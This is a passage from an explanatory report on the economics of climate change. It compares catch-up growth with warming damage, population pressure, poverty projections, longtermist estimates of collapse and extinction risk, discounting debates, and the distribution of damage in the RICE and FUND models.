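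The death tolls could also be higher. Carleton and colleagues project 383 extra deaths per 100,000 in Bangladesh under very high emissions if neither income growth nor adaptation protects people. This is about 29 per cent of the deaths in a population of constant size with today's life expectancy, and it would raise the required growth from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. If Niger's death rate rose by 50 per cent, the country would need growth of about 1.4 per cent, slightly more than it has had since 2000.

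Valuing life at a poorer country's own rate instead lowers the growth needed. With the *u* of 0.5 that Jones and Klenow's figures imply for Malawi, the growth Niger needs under very high emissions falls from 1.0 to about 0.5 per cent, because the extra deaths then count for very little.

Better health could make up for some missing growth. Life expectancy in Niger has risen from around 50 to 61 years since 2000, even though incomes have grown slowly. With *u* at 5 and no growth, about four more years of life expectancy would compensate for both the deaths and the lost income from 2°C of further warming. With *u* at 0.5, no realistic increase would be enough, because even a small loss of income then counts as worse than losing many years of life.

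### Population growth

Population growth could lower incomes in these countries more than warming does. *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure* (Henderson, Jang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two by treating both as pressure on land. A country's land has to support more people as the population grows, and it may support them less well as the climate changes.

Henderson and colleagues estimated the quality of land from where people live now, since people within a country tend to crowd into places with good soil, a mild climate and access to water. They divided 164 countries into 237,023 grid squares and estimated how much each feature of the land and climate affects population density. Because they compared places only within the same country, differences between national governments do not distort the estimates. They then replaced today's climate with projections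 for 2071–2100.

Leaving out a small adjustment for capital, their model gives

income compared with no change = (land quality ÷ population)^(1/3)

Land quality and population are both measured as multiples of their 2010 levels. The exponent is one third because the model assumes that land and other natural resources account for a quarter of production, a reasonable share for poor countries but probably too high for rich ones. Doubling the population therefore lowers income per person by 21 per cent, as does halving land quality.

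In Tanzania, very high emissions (RCP8.5) lower income by 19 per cent, while population growth lowers it by 46 per cent. In Angola, climate change alone lowers income by 20 per cent, and the two together lower it by 63 per cent. In India, where population growth is slower, the two together lower income by 18 per cent, but population is still the larger source of uncertainty. India's income varies by roughly 30 percentage points between the lowest and highest population forecasts, and by about 10 between the lowest and highest emissions.

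These losses are relative to a future with the population and climate of 2010, so Tanzanians could still become richer than they are today if other sources of growth outweigh the losses.

Population growth differs especially sharply between Niger and Bangladesh. In the United Nations projections that Henderson and colleagues use, Niger's population grows about tenfold between 2010 and 2100, while Bangladesh's ends up almost unchanged. By their formula, population growth lowers income per person by 54 per cent in Niger and by very little in Bangladesh.

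Niger's past income growth already includes this effect. Its population has been growing by more than 3 per cent a year, which by the formula takes about one percentage point off annual growth in income per person. If population growth slowed to 1 per cent a year, income per person would grow about 0.7 percentage points faster. That increase alone is more than the growth Niger needs to make up for 2°C of further warming.

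The 54 per cent loss holds if Niger depends on land as much in 2100 as poor countries do now. If the country industrialised and the share of land and natural resources in production fell to a tenth, a tenfold increase in population would lower income by about 28 per cent instead. More people can also produce more inventions, but not if the technological frontier is frozen.

Whether population matters more than climate also depends on how much damage one expects from warming. Henderson and colleagues find that no country loses more than 33 per cent from climate change. Under RCP8.5, countries in the poorer half lose 9 to 10 per cent of their combined output. Burke and colleagues project losses of more than 90 per cent in 20 countries, which is more than even a tenfold increase in population would cause. Henderson and colleagues leave out rising seas and most of the damage from extreme weather,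 so their estimates of climate damage are probably too low.

They reject the conclusion that climate change is therefore unimportant. Other countries produce most of the emissions that will harm poor countries, whereas population growth in poor countries results largely from decisions made there. Slower population growth may also raise average welfare but reduce the number of people who benefit.

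### Extreme poverty

*How many people will live in poverty because of climate change?* (Moyer, Pirzadeh and colleagues, 2023) projects poverty in 175 countries up to 2070. Its model, International Futures, lowers each country's GDP using the damage formula from Nordhaus's DICE model. It also makes incomes more unequal as temperatures rise, based on how inequality changed with temperature between 2003 and 2017. The model then estimates how many people live on less than $1.90 a day with and without these effects.

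| | Extreme poverty in 2070 without climate change | Added by climate change, 2050 | Added by climate change, 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, RCP2.6 | under 5 million | 9 million | 4 million |
| SSP2, RCP4.5 | under 25 million | 40 million | 32 million |
| SSP3, RCP6.0 | under 350 million | 78 million | 130 million |
| SSP4, RCP6.0 | under 350 million | 73 million | 117 million |
| SSP5, RCP8.5 | under 5 million | 20 million | 39 million |

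Their central estimate for 2050 is 40 million more people in extreme poverty, with a range of 9 to 78 million across scenarios. The range does not measure statistical uncertainty.

Even with climate change, the number of people in extreme poverty falls between 2017 and 2070 in every scenario. It was about 707 million in 2017, and by 2070 it falls to at most about 480 million in SSP3 and under 60 million in SSP2. In SSP2, though, climate change more than doubles the number still in extreme poverty. Economic growth matters more here than the amount of warming. Climate change adds far fewer poor people in SSP5 than in SSP3, even though SSP5 has the highest emissions.

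The International Futures model may underestimate the problem because it leaves out food prices, which matter especially to poor families. Moyer and colleagues compare their results with a World Bank study by Hallegatte and colleagues, who simulated household incomes and included food prices. That study estimated 122 million more people in extreme poverty in 2030 under SSP4 and RCP8.5, while International Futures gives 48 million under the same assumptions.

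Moyer and colleagues' separate estimate for climate tipping points, which adds as many as 306 million people to extreme poverty in 2070, is almost certainly too high. They take the size of the effect from a study by Dietz and colleagues, who found that tipping points would raise the social cost of carbon by about 25 per cent. But they model it as a 25 per cent loss of GDP by 2100. If warming would otherwise reduce GDP by 4 per cent, increasing the damage by a quarter would make the loss 5 per cent.

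In *The Present-Day Poverty Consequences of Climate Change*, Bentze, Mahler and Wollburg (2025) instead use national economic and weather data from 1960 to 2024 to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect GDP. They use climate models to estimate the weather each country would have had without human emissions. They then convert the lost GDP into lost household income or consumption, with larger percentage losses for poorer households.

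Climate change had added an estimated 79 million people to extreme poverty by 2024, out of a total of 808 million living on less than $3 a day. In 2050 it would add 98 million with low emissions and 141 million with very high emissions, and about 87 per cent of the world's extreme poor would live in sub-Saharan Africa. The world's extreme poverty rate would still fall from 9.9 per cent in 2024 to 7.2 per cent in 2050 with low emissions and 7.6 per cent with very high emissions.

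These projections look much worse than those of Moyer and colleagues, in large part because Bentze and colleagues include the 79 million people whom climate change has already made poor. They project an increase of only 19 to 62 million between 2024 and 2050, which is close to the 9 to 78 million from International Futures. The comparison is rough because the two studies also use different poverty lines.

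Bentze and colleagues borrow the form of their equation from the retracted study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz. They estimate it from national data, which avoids the error in the regional figures for Uzbekistan. However, correlations between nearby countries could still make their estimates less certain than they appear.

Economic growth can also reduce the number of people whom climate change keeps in extreme poverty. In South Asia, the estimated number fell from 39 million in 2014 to 16 million in 2024, because rising incomes lifted more people well above the poverty line. In sub-Saharan Africa, it has reached 39 million and is still rising.

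### The poorest tenth

According to Bentze and colleagues, climate change has already reduced consumption by about 6 per cent for the poorest tenth of the world's people and by 0.5 per cent for the richest tenth. On the logarithmic scale, the loss to the poorest tenth is about twelve times as large.

The poorest people can end up worse off even when average income rises a lot. In the frozen-frontier calculation, world average income rises by 35 per cent if incomes stay flat in sub-Saharan Africa while every other region keeps catching up. Most of the poorest tenth would then live in countries with no growth to offset climate damage. If they suffered losses like Niger's from 2°C of further warming, they would have 16 per cent less income than today's poor and live about two years less.

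Growth within a poor country may not reach its poorest people either. If Niger's income per person grew by 1 per cent a year until 2100, it would roughly double before accounting for climate damage. After 2°C of further warming, the poorest tenth of its people would be worse off than today's poorest tenth if their share of national income fell by more than a third. Under very high emissions, any fall in their share would make them worse off. Warming itself tends to reduce their share, because it tends to take a larger percentage of income from poorer households.

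Greater equality could therefore prevent much of the harm. Moyer and colleagues estimate that cutting income inequality by about 10 per cent worldwide would cancel the increase in extreme poverty from climate change under medium emissions. A cut of that size is similar to the gap between average inequality in sub-Saharan Africa and in East Asia. Under high emissions (RCP8.5), the required cut is about 15 per cent.

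## Centuries after 2100 and the chance of collapse

Most studies of climate damage stop at 2100, but the damage will continue after that. According to Halstead, carbon dioxide in the air will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to its natural level unless people remove it. Under current policy, the sea will probably rise by 75 centimetres this century and by about 10 metres over 10,000 years.

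The gain from catch-up can also last, but it stops growing once the income gap closes if the frontier is held fixed. The harm from climate change can keep growing for as long as people burn fossil fuels.

### A settled world

Consider​ing a world several centuries from now with no new technology, catch-up has finished and emissions have stopped, but warming permanently raises death rates and lowers incomes. If the gain from catch-up and the harm from warming no longer change, people in 2500 are as well off as people in 2300, and both compare with people today in the same way. The passage of time alone therefore does not reverse the result, which depends on the size of the lasting harm.

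The table shows how much income everyone would have to lose for average utility to fall back to today's level. The calculations use the populations expected in 2100 and give a year of life the same weight as in the United States (*u* = 5). In the last column, poorer countries close only half of the gap in log income, so a country that starts at a tenth of rich-country income would level off at about a third.

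| Lasting rise in death rates | Income loss that cancels full catch-up | Income loss that cancels half catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 40% |
| 10% | 72% | 35% |
| 25% | 69% | 28% |
| 50% | 63% | 16% |
| 100% | 52% | none needed |

Without any damage to incomes, death rates at every age would have to be almost four times today's to cancel full catch-up, and about 1.8 times today's to cancel half of it. These thresholds are cautious because they leave out the longer lives that existing medicine could bring.

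Most published estimates of the harm in 2100 are well below these levels, but three kinds of damage could still overturn the result later. One is a permanent effect on growth. If heat made a fully caught-up economy shrink by 0.1 per cent a year, the whole gain would be lost after about 1,340 years, or after about 535 years at 0.25 per cent. Even a very small decline therefore matters over centuries, but the evidence that countries keep borrowing methods from one another makes an endless decline unlikely.

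Halstead estimates that burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would most likely warm the world by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. If damage kept rising with the square of the warming, the 3.1 per cent loss that Barrage and Nordhaus find at 3°C would become 17 per cent at 7°C and 31 per cent at 9.5°C. Either loss would leave some of the gain from half catch-up. But that formula comes from studies of much smaller warming, so there is little reason to trust it at these temperatures.

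The sea could also rise faster than people can adapt. A collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would raise it by about 5 metres in 100 years, and Halstead thinks this would probably flood many large cities, especially in Asia. A rise of 10 metres over 10,000 years would average only 10 centimetres a century, slow enough for people to move as they replace old buildings.

Over such long periods, counting extra deaths becomes misleading, because everyone dies once. In a population of constant size, a higher risk of death makes people die younger but does not keep adding to the number who die. With 10.2 billion people and a life expectancy of 82, about 124 million people are born each year. If a 2 per cent rise in the risk of death shortens each of their lives by three months, humanity loses about 30 million years of life annually compared with a world without warming. Over 1,000 years, that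 is equivalent to some 370 million whole lives.

### Halstead's argument

Halstead writes from the viewpoint of longtermism, the idea that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. On this view, the worst outcomes are those that last, such as extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or centuries of economic stagnation. Halstead argues that climate change is very harmful but unlikely to cause any of these.

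In 2022, Halstead put the chance of 4°C of warming on current policies at around 5 per cent and the chance of 6°C at well below 1 per cent. The first figure still fits the newest scenarios, in which current policies have about a 1 in 20 chance of leading to more than 3.9°C by 2100. Halstead expects average living standards to keep rising at such temperatures.

Extinction would require something much worse, most plausibly a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Models suggest that this needs a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, compared with 415 when Halstead was writing, and there is not enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach it. Life has also survived several periods when the Earth was 17°C warmer. Halstead modelled the direct risk of extinction in several ways and struggled to get an estimate above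 1 in 100,000 over all time.

Halstead accepts that the distant past is an imperfect guide. Before the Cretaceous period, which began 145 million years ago, rapid warming coincided with mass extinctions. One explanation is that Pangea, the single continent of that era, removed carbon dioxide from the air poorly. Human ancestors later survived temperatures 2.5 to 4°C above pre-industrial levels, but they did not depend on farming. As far as anyone knows, the world has never warmed by 4°C in a century from a climate like today's.

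Some tipping points could be catastrophic without causing extinction. In some models, once carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million, changes in clouds add 8°C to the 5°C of warming already reached. Halstead thinks this could kill hundreds of millions of people, but finds it hard to see how emissions could now push the concentration that high. A collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards is more likely. In models, the chance of this is 1 to 5 per cent with 4°C of warming, which is probably an underestimate. A collapse could weaken the monsoons on which India and West Africa rely.

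Climate change could also contribute to a war between great powers. Halstead's best guess is that such indirect effects have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse. The highest chance Halstead can justify is about 1 in 1,000. Halstead stresses that many of the inputs to these estimates have almost no research behind them.

Halstead is much less confident about the future in general. Halstead thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance of no economic growth from 2100 onwards, and a more than 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will drive growth above 10 per cent a year. Halstead also sees a more than 10 per cent chance that a disaster will kill over a tenth of the world's people before 2100, and is most concerned about nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

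Stagnation after 2100 would do little to weaken the case for catch-up, which already assumes that invention stops. A disaster could weaken it much more, because survivors would live with the heat for thousands of years without the wealth that was supposed to protect them. Carleton and colleagues project 221 extra deaths per 100,000 under very high emissions, without income growth or adaptation, which would shorten lives by nearly three years. The toll after a disaster could be higher still, because that projection assumes incomes no lower than today's.

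The possibility of collapse also weakens the rule that the hottest futures are the richest. Halstead notes one exception, a "boom and bust" in which the world grows rich on fossil fuels and then collapses.

A collapse that cut everyone's income to a tenth of today's and life expectancy to 50 would be a loss of about 3.2 on the logarithmic scale, with *u* at 5. If poorer countries keep catching up only as fast as they did from 2000 to 2019, the gain by 2100 is about 0.23 after subtracting the milder losses from warming. A 7 per cent chance of collapse would cancel that gain, and a higher chance would leave people worse off on average than today. With full catch-up, the chance would have to be about 29 per cent to cancel the gain.

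Halstead's highest estimate of the risk from climate change, 1 in 1,000, is far below both. The estimate of more than 10 per cent for disasters of all kinds is above the first, although many disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would not leave the survivors this poor. On Halstead's numbers, nuclear war and pandemics are more likely than warming to prevent people in 2100 from being better off.

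### The critics and the replies

*Climate change and longtermism* explains that Halstead's report was research for *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill considers warming of 7 to 10°C, far more than most studies cover. In a passage quoted in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser, 2022), MacAskill expects enormous harm to poor tropical countries and calls it a "colossal injustice", but finds it hard to see how even this would lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. His best guess is that crops could survive in most regions even at 15°C.

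Torres (2022) attacked these claims in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and asked climate scientists for their views. The blog post *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reproduces two of the answers. Timothy Lenton, who directs the Global Systems Institute at the University of Exeter, called the claim about 15°C "complete nonsense", saying that 3°C would already cause major problems for farming and for where people can live. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of civilisations at the University of Cambridge, said that 10°C would expose billions of people to lethal heat and probably displace billions. He thought it "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse on the grounds that farming would still be possible somewhere. According to *Is our future to be decided by the people most isolated* (2023), an online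 discussion of the article, the climate scientist Michael Mann called MacAskill's argument "bizarre and Panglossian at best".

A reader's comment under Torres's article makes the objection about crops more precise. Maize and rice die at about 45 to 47°C, but they lose nearly all their yield if temperatures reach about 30 to 34°C during flowering. The temperature that kills a crop is therefore the wrong limit to use, because plants can survive and still produce almost no grain.

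The replies mostly concern how fairly Torres describes the other side. Torres accuses longtermist writers of painting a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis, and another reader answers that Halstead calls it one of the most important problems in the world. Torres also reported that five of the experts thanked in MacAskill's book had never been consulted. A comment from the book's team says they had contacted four of them and thanked the fifth by mistake. This dispute is irrelevant to how dangerous extreme warming would be.

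The disagreement about 15°C matters less than it seems because burning all recoverable fuel would most likely cause about half that much warming. Kemp's objection is more important because it also applies at lower temperatures. A society can collapse through war, migration or failed government long before its land becomes unfarmable. The chapter *Existential Change* also criticises writers who replace the hard question about collapse with an easier one, such as whether the Earth will become uninhabitable. Kemp (2023) adds that climate change is hard to separate from other ecological pressures, and considers "Is climate change an existential threat?" a poor question.

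Halstead tries to estimate the indirect risks, so this criticism applies only partly. But the economic models that predict rising living standards leave out war and mass migration. A commenter in *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such models therefore cannot show that the risk of collapse is low. The commenter adds that this is no reason to think the risk is very high. Halstead's figure of 1 in 100,000 looks too precise for a subject with so little evidence, though the critics quoted here offer no figure of their own.

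### How a small chance can dominate

An expected value is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a very bad outcome can matter a lot even if it is unlikely. The milder losses from warming amount to 0.07 on the logarithmic scale. A 2 per cent chance of the collapse described above, with its loss of 3.2, adds about as much to the expected loss (0.064). Economists worry especially about "fat tails", where the probability of an extreme outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) calls this the most worrying climate risk, citing the economist Martin Weitzman.

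Extinction can dominate at much lower probabilities, because it also removes every later generation. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, built this into a model of the climate and the economy. They assume that the chance of extinction in any one year is

*p* = *p*₀ + *b* × (*T* − 1)

*T* is warming above pre-industrial temperatures and is at least 1°C. *p*₀ is the annual risk from everything else, which is set at 1 in 1,000, following the Stern Review. *b* is the extra annual risk from each degree of warming above 1°C. Nobody knows its value, so the analysis uses a range from zero to 1 in 100. If warming stays at 2°C for a century, humanity's chance of surviving that century is 82 per cent when *b* is 1 in 1,000 and 33 per cent when it is 1 in 100.

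They then compare a future without climate policy with one that limits warming to 3°C. At first they leave out all ordinary climate damage, so the policy costs money and its only benefit is a lower risk of extinction. When they add up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, the policy is worthwhile even at the lowest nonzero risk they test, 1 in 10 million a year for each degree of warming.

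A simplified calculation shows why. If the yearly risk *p*₀ is constant, humanity can expect to last 1/*p*₀ years, which is 1,000 years here. A small extra yearly risk *h* shortens that time by about *h*/*p*₀² years. If a hotter future is 2°C warmer and *b* is 1 in 10 million, *h* is 2 in 10 million and humanity loses 0.2 years on average. With *u* at 5, that loss is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 1 per cent for a century. The table applies the same method to other risks.

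| Chance that warming ends humanity | Expected years lost | Equivalent cut in consumption for a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (Halstead's best guess for indirect risks) | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 5,000 (*b* of 1 in 10 million) | 0.2 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (Halstead's upper figure) | 1 | 5% |
| 1 in 50 (*b* of 1 in 100,000) | 20 | 62% |

The lowest extinction risk that Méjean and colleagues test is 20 times Halstead's best guess. At that best guess, ordinary damage to health and income matters far more than extinction, though the two matter about equally at Halstead's upper figure.

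The result also depends on how one values people who may never exist. Méjean and colleagues represent this with a number, *β*, from 0 to 1. At 1, the measure is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so an early end to humanity is an enormous loss. At 0, the measure is average wellbeing, and losing future generations matters only if it changes that average. In one comparison without ordinary damage, the policy becomes worthwhile under the average view only when *b* reaches about 3 in a million, about 30 times the level needed under the total view.

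Méjean and colleagues find that the calculation has to cover at least 10,000 years, because a shorter period leaves out so much of the benefit of acting that doing nothing can wrongly look best.

Other threats to humanity's survival reduce the value of preventing the threat from warming. If the yearly risk from everything else were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, humanity could expect to last only a century, and the same extra risk from warming would shorten its expected future by a hundredth as many years. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes the same effect through the discount rate, the rate at which future benefits lose weight. In its model, that rate is the individual death rate plus the risk of extinction, minus the birth rate. People who think extinction is more likely therefore give less weight to the future they would be protecting.

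## What being better off than today justifies

Even if catch-up leaves people in 2100 better off than people today, after counting the deaths from warming, warming could still do serious harm and cutting emissions could still be worth the money. The harm from warming and the value of cutting emissions both depend on how people in 2100 would have lived with less warming.

In an invented world, average income is $20,000 today and would be $40,000 in 2100 without warming. Warming lowers that future income by 10 per cent and raises death rates by 10 per cent. Cutting emissions now would halve both effects. The last row uses the logarithmic scale, with a year of life valued as in the United States (*u* = 5).

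| | Today | 2100 without cuts | 2100 with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $20,000 | $36,000 | $38,000 |
| Rise in death rates from warming | none | 10% | 5% |
| Welfare compared with today | 0 | +0.49 | +0.59 |

People in 2100 are much better off than people today in both futures, but the cuts still add 0.10 to their welfare. If a year of that benefit costs each person today $400, or 2 per cent of a year's income, welfare today falls by only 0.02 and the cuts are well worth making. If it costs $3,000, welfare today falls by 0.16 and they are not worth making. We can't work out which cost is right from the fact that people in 2100 will be better off than people today.

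### Gains for some and deaths for others

Most of the people killed by climate change will not be those who gain most from growth. Bressler estimates that 75 per cent of the deaths from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide will occur in southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and only 2 per cent in Europe. Within those poorer regions, the risk is also greatest for the people who benefit least from growth, because income protects people from heat.

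Utilitarians would add up the gains and losses anyway. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, write the utilitarian rule as a sum of everyone's wellbeing:

*W* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

The case for adding up gains and losses across people is that it treats everyone impartially, because a given gain in wellbeing counts the same whoever receives it, wherever and whenever they live. Refusing to add them up would also rule out many things most people accept, such as building a road that will help millions but on which someone will eventually die.

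But if gains and losses are added across people, many small gains can outweigh a death. Suppose someone who dies loses 12 years of life, and each year counts as 5 on a scale where doubling one person's income for a year counts as 0.69. The loss is 60, so doubling 87 people's incomes for a year outweighs it. So does raising about 6,000 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year, which they would hardly notice. Critics object that nobody experiences the combined gain and that the person who died gets no part of it.

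This objection is weaker when the same people get the higher income and bear the extra risk. Most Bangladeshis would probably accept a 5 per cent higher risk of death in return for three times their present income. Someone in Niger whose income stays flat would get no such compensation for the extra risk.

Another objection is that emitters cause these deaths rather than merely failing to prevent them. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, argues that a country may have no duty to send famine relief abroad, but it certainly must not cause a famine there for its own economic benefit. On this view, cutting emissions is more like returning stolen property than giving to charity. Bressler estimates that the lifetime emissions of about six average Americans cause one death somewhere in the world by 2300. Rising incomes in Vietnam do not make up for that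 death. The objection is weaker against a poor country that burns coal to power its first hospitals.

Even a utilitarian who thinks the gains from growth outweigh the deaths from climate change can justify those deaths only if people could not have had the same gains without the emissions. If Vietnam could grow just as fast with cleaner energy, its growth would not justify the deaths.

Prioritarians also add, but they give extra weight to people who are worse off. They first apply a function *g* that rises more and more slowly:

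*W* = *g*(*v*₁) + *g*(*v*₂) + … + *g*(*v*ₙ)

Suppose that *g* is the square root and two people have lifetime wellbeing of 100 and 400. A change that takes 20 from the first and gives 30 to the second raises the utilitarian total by 10 but lowers the prioritarian total from 30 to about 29.7. The better-off person would have to gain about 43 to make up for the other's loss.

Giving priority to the worst off adds weight to deaths in poor countries, but also to catch-up growth. It can also weaken the case for sacrifices today if the people who benefit later will be richer. In *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes*, stronger aversion to inequality lowers the optimal level of emission cuts when discounting is low.

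### Discounting because future people will be richer

Economists usually give future losses less weight than present ones. The Ramsey formula sets the yearly discount rate:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With log utility, *η* is 1. Pure time preference, *δ*, gives wellbeing itself less weight simply because it comes later.

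The table shows how much a loss of $100 in 75 years counts today if *δ* is zero and *η* is 2, the value Nordhaus uses.

| Growth a year | Discount rate | Weight of a $100 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | $5 |
| 1% | 2% | $23 |
| 0% | 0% | $100 |
| −0.5% | −1% | $212 |

If the frontier stopped advancing, incomes in rich countries would hardly grow, so this reason for discounting would largely disappear there but remain in countries that are catching up.

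Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over long periods. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, calculate that a dollar invested for 200 years must return at least $16 at the Stern Review's rate of 1.4 per cent, but $206 at 2.7 per cent.

Pure time preference is the harder term to defend. Adler and Treich reject it because a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them. With Nordhaus's *δ* of 1.5 per cent, a death in 2200 would count less than a quarter as much as one in 2100. The philosopher Joseph Heath replies that without pure time preference, we could have a duty to make extreme sacrifices, because money we invest rather than spend can keep growing for our descendants. Tarsney answers that we can limit how much we owe to others without pretending that later deaths matter less.

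Discounting for growth seems fairer, since it avoids taking from poorer people today to benefit richer people later. But the same principle should apply to people alive now. With *η* at 2, an extra dollar is worth 400 times as much to someone with $3,000 as to someone with $60,000, so a transfer from the richer person to the poorer one would be worthwhile even if 99 per cent of the money were lost. Tarsney points out that people who use this reasoning to discount the future are rarely eager to apply it to present-day poverty.

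### Losses that growth does not shrink

Tarsney's main objection is that growth makes a lost dollar matter less but doesn't make a lost life matter less. In one example, losing the last 20 years of a 100-year life reduces wellbeing twice as much as spending 20 per cent less every year.

The same result holds when deaths are valued in dollars. If the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, it grows at the same rate as income, *g*. With *η* at 1 and no pure time preference, the discount rate is also *g*, so the growth and the discounting cancel. A death in 2100 then counts as much as a death today, however rich people have become.

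This does not reverse the favourable comparison with today, because consumption-equivalent welfare already counts lost years without discounting them. But it does mean that the wealth of future people is not a reason to give the deaths less weight again.

Growth also does little to replace a lost species or to help people who remain poor. Tarsney therefore proposes listing ordinary economic losses separately from irreplaceable environmental losses, harm to the worst off, deaths and the risk of catastrophe. This would make the moral choices easier to see, but a government deciding how much to spend would still have to weigh the items against one another.

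### When the victims are poorer than the people who pay

The Ramsey formula usually compares an average person today with an average person in the future. Climate policy often asks a rich person today to pay for something that will help a poor person later. Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Discounting, Risk and Inequality* (2013) gives a discount rate for each pair of people. With log utility it is

rate = (1 ÷ years) × log(recipient's income ÷ payer's income)

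Suppose that average income in Niger doubles from $1,800 to $3,600 over 75 years. If a Nigerien with the average income pays today and a Nigerien with the average income benefits 75 years later, the rate is +0.9 per cent a year. If an American with an income of $60,000 pays instead, the rate is −3.8 per cent, because a dollar is worth almost 17 times as much to the recipient. The rate is negative despite Niger's growth because the recipient is still far poorer than the payer.

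Emission cuts help rich people too. If half the benefit goes to someone who will have $240,000, a dollar of benefit still counts 8.5 times as much as a dollar of cost, almost entirely because of the half that goes to the poorer person. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that over long periods the discount rate depends mainly on the poorest people in the worst scenarios. They conclude that a negative rate may be right for climate policy, both for this reason and because future growth is uncertain and emission cuts bring the largest benefits when the climate turns out badly.

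Tarsney accepts the reasoning but thinks a yearly rate is a confusing way to express it. Someone with half the payer's income gains as much from a dollar in 100 years as in 50, but the rate is −0.7 per cent in the first case and −1.4 per cent in the second. The gain depends on how poor the recipient is, not on how long the payer waits. This seems right, and it avoids the mistake of compounding a negative rate over centuries.

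### Slower catch-up and the carbon tax

The pace of catch-up affects how much today's governments should do about emissions. Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Climate Policy and the Future of World Economic Development*, measured this effect with RICE, a version of Nordhaus's model with 12 regions. They used it to calculate the optimal carbon tax, which balances the cost of cutting emissions against the harm avoided.

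RICE normally assumes that poorer regions close 10 per cent of their remaining productivity gap every decade, or about 1 per cent a year. Budolfson and colleagues doubt this. China's productivity was 42 per cent of the American level in 2007 and 43 per cent in their latest data, while Africa's had fallen relative to America's over the longer run. They tested convergence at twice the usual rate, half the usual rate, and zero.

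Slower catch-up raises the optimal carbon tax in the near term because the victims of warming will be poorer. Later in the century it lowers the tax because a poorer world can afford less. Assuming no catch-up at all raises today's tax about as much as cutting the rate of pure time preference by half a percentage point.

Population growth strengthens the effect. With no convergence and the United Nations' high population path, the optimal tax for 2015 rises from $90 to $200 per ton of carbon, or from about $25 to $55 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With half-speed convergence and the medium population path, the near-term tax rises by 36 per cent.

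Successful catch-up weakens the case for urgent cuts but does not remove it. The $90 tax comes from a model in which poorer regions catch up quickly and future people are much richer than people today.

### Damage that falls on the poorest

RICE treats everyone in a region as having the same income. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) divides each region's population into fifths by income, then varies how the damage is shared among them without changing its total.

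In the example, each person in one group earns $4,000 a year, and each person in an equally large group earns $40,000. Damage of 5 per cent of income costs one person from each group a combined $2,200. The last column adds the effect on average utility.

| How the damage falls | Loss at $4,000 | Loss at $40,000 | Fall in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | 5% | 5% | 0.05 |
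| The same dollars for everyone | 27.5% | 2.75% | 0.17 |
| In inverse proportion to income | 50% | 0.5% | 0.35 |

The same fall in average income can therefore do up to seven times as much harm. If climate damage costs everyone the same amount of money and governments adopt no climate policy, the poorest fifth of people in Africa gain little from growth or eventually lose what they gained. If damage is instead inversely proportional to income, their incomes don't grow even under the policy that is optimal in the RICE model.

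In the inverse case, Nordhaus's discounting gives about the same optimal carbon price as Stern's much lower discount rate does when damage is averaged across each region. How damage is shared can therefore matter as much as the choice between their discount rates.

The inverse case is probably too severe overall. Dennig and colleagues cite a study that found tropical storm damage rises with income, but less than proportionally. The estimates by Bentze and colleagues fit this pattern. The richest tenth of people lose a far smaller share of their consumption than the poorest tenth, but they consume so much more that they lose more dollars.

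Governments could instead protect the poor by redistributing income. Dennig and colleagues find that if rich and poor people lose the same dollar amount to climate change, each region would have to tax consumption at 65 per cent and share the revenue equally among its people to bring the optimal carbon price back to the level in the RICE model. Few countries are likely to redistribute that much.

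### Development as a defence

If poverty makes warming so harmful, helping poor countries grow might do more good than cutting emissions. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1992 that rapid development might be poor countries' best defence against climate change. *Schelling's Conjecture on Climate and Development* (Anthoff and Tol, 2011) tested this with FUND, a model that estimates climate damage to health, farming, coasts and other sectors in 16 regions.

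They calculated the income elasticity of climate damage, which is the percentage change in damage when income rises by 1 per cent. A negative elasticity means growth reduces the damage, as Schelling expected. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1, damage rises in dollars but falls as a share of income. Nordhaus's DICE model cannot be used to test Schelling's argument because it assumes an elasticity of 1.

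Among regions that warming harms overall, economic growth reduces climate damage (a negative elasticity) only in the former Soviet Union, for about a decade, and in sub-Saharan Africa, until towards the middle of the century. Malaria and diarrhoea account for much of the early damage in Africa, and basic health care sharply reduces deaths from both. Later, farm losses make up more of the total, and growth no longer reduces the damage. Anthoff and Tol conclude that emission cuts are then clearly the better way to limit it.

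The result may understate the value of development. FUND's scenario assumes that every poor region grows quickly, so Africa soon gets past the stage where growth helps most. Anthoff and Tol think that in a region that stayed poor all century, even small increases in income might remain the best protection. Rising incomes also play a much larger role in preventing heat deaths in the newer projections by Carleton and colleagues.

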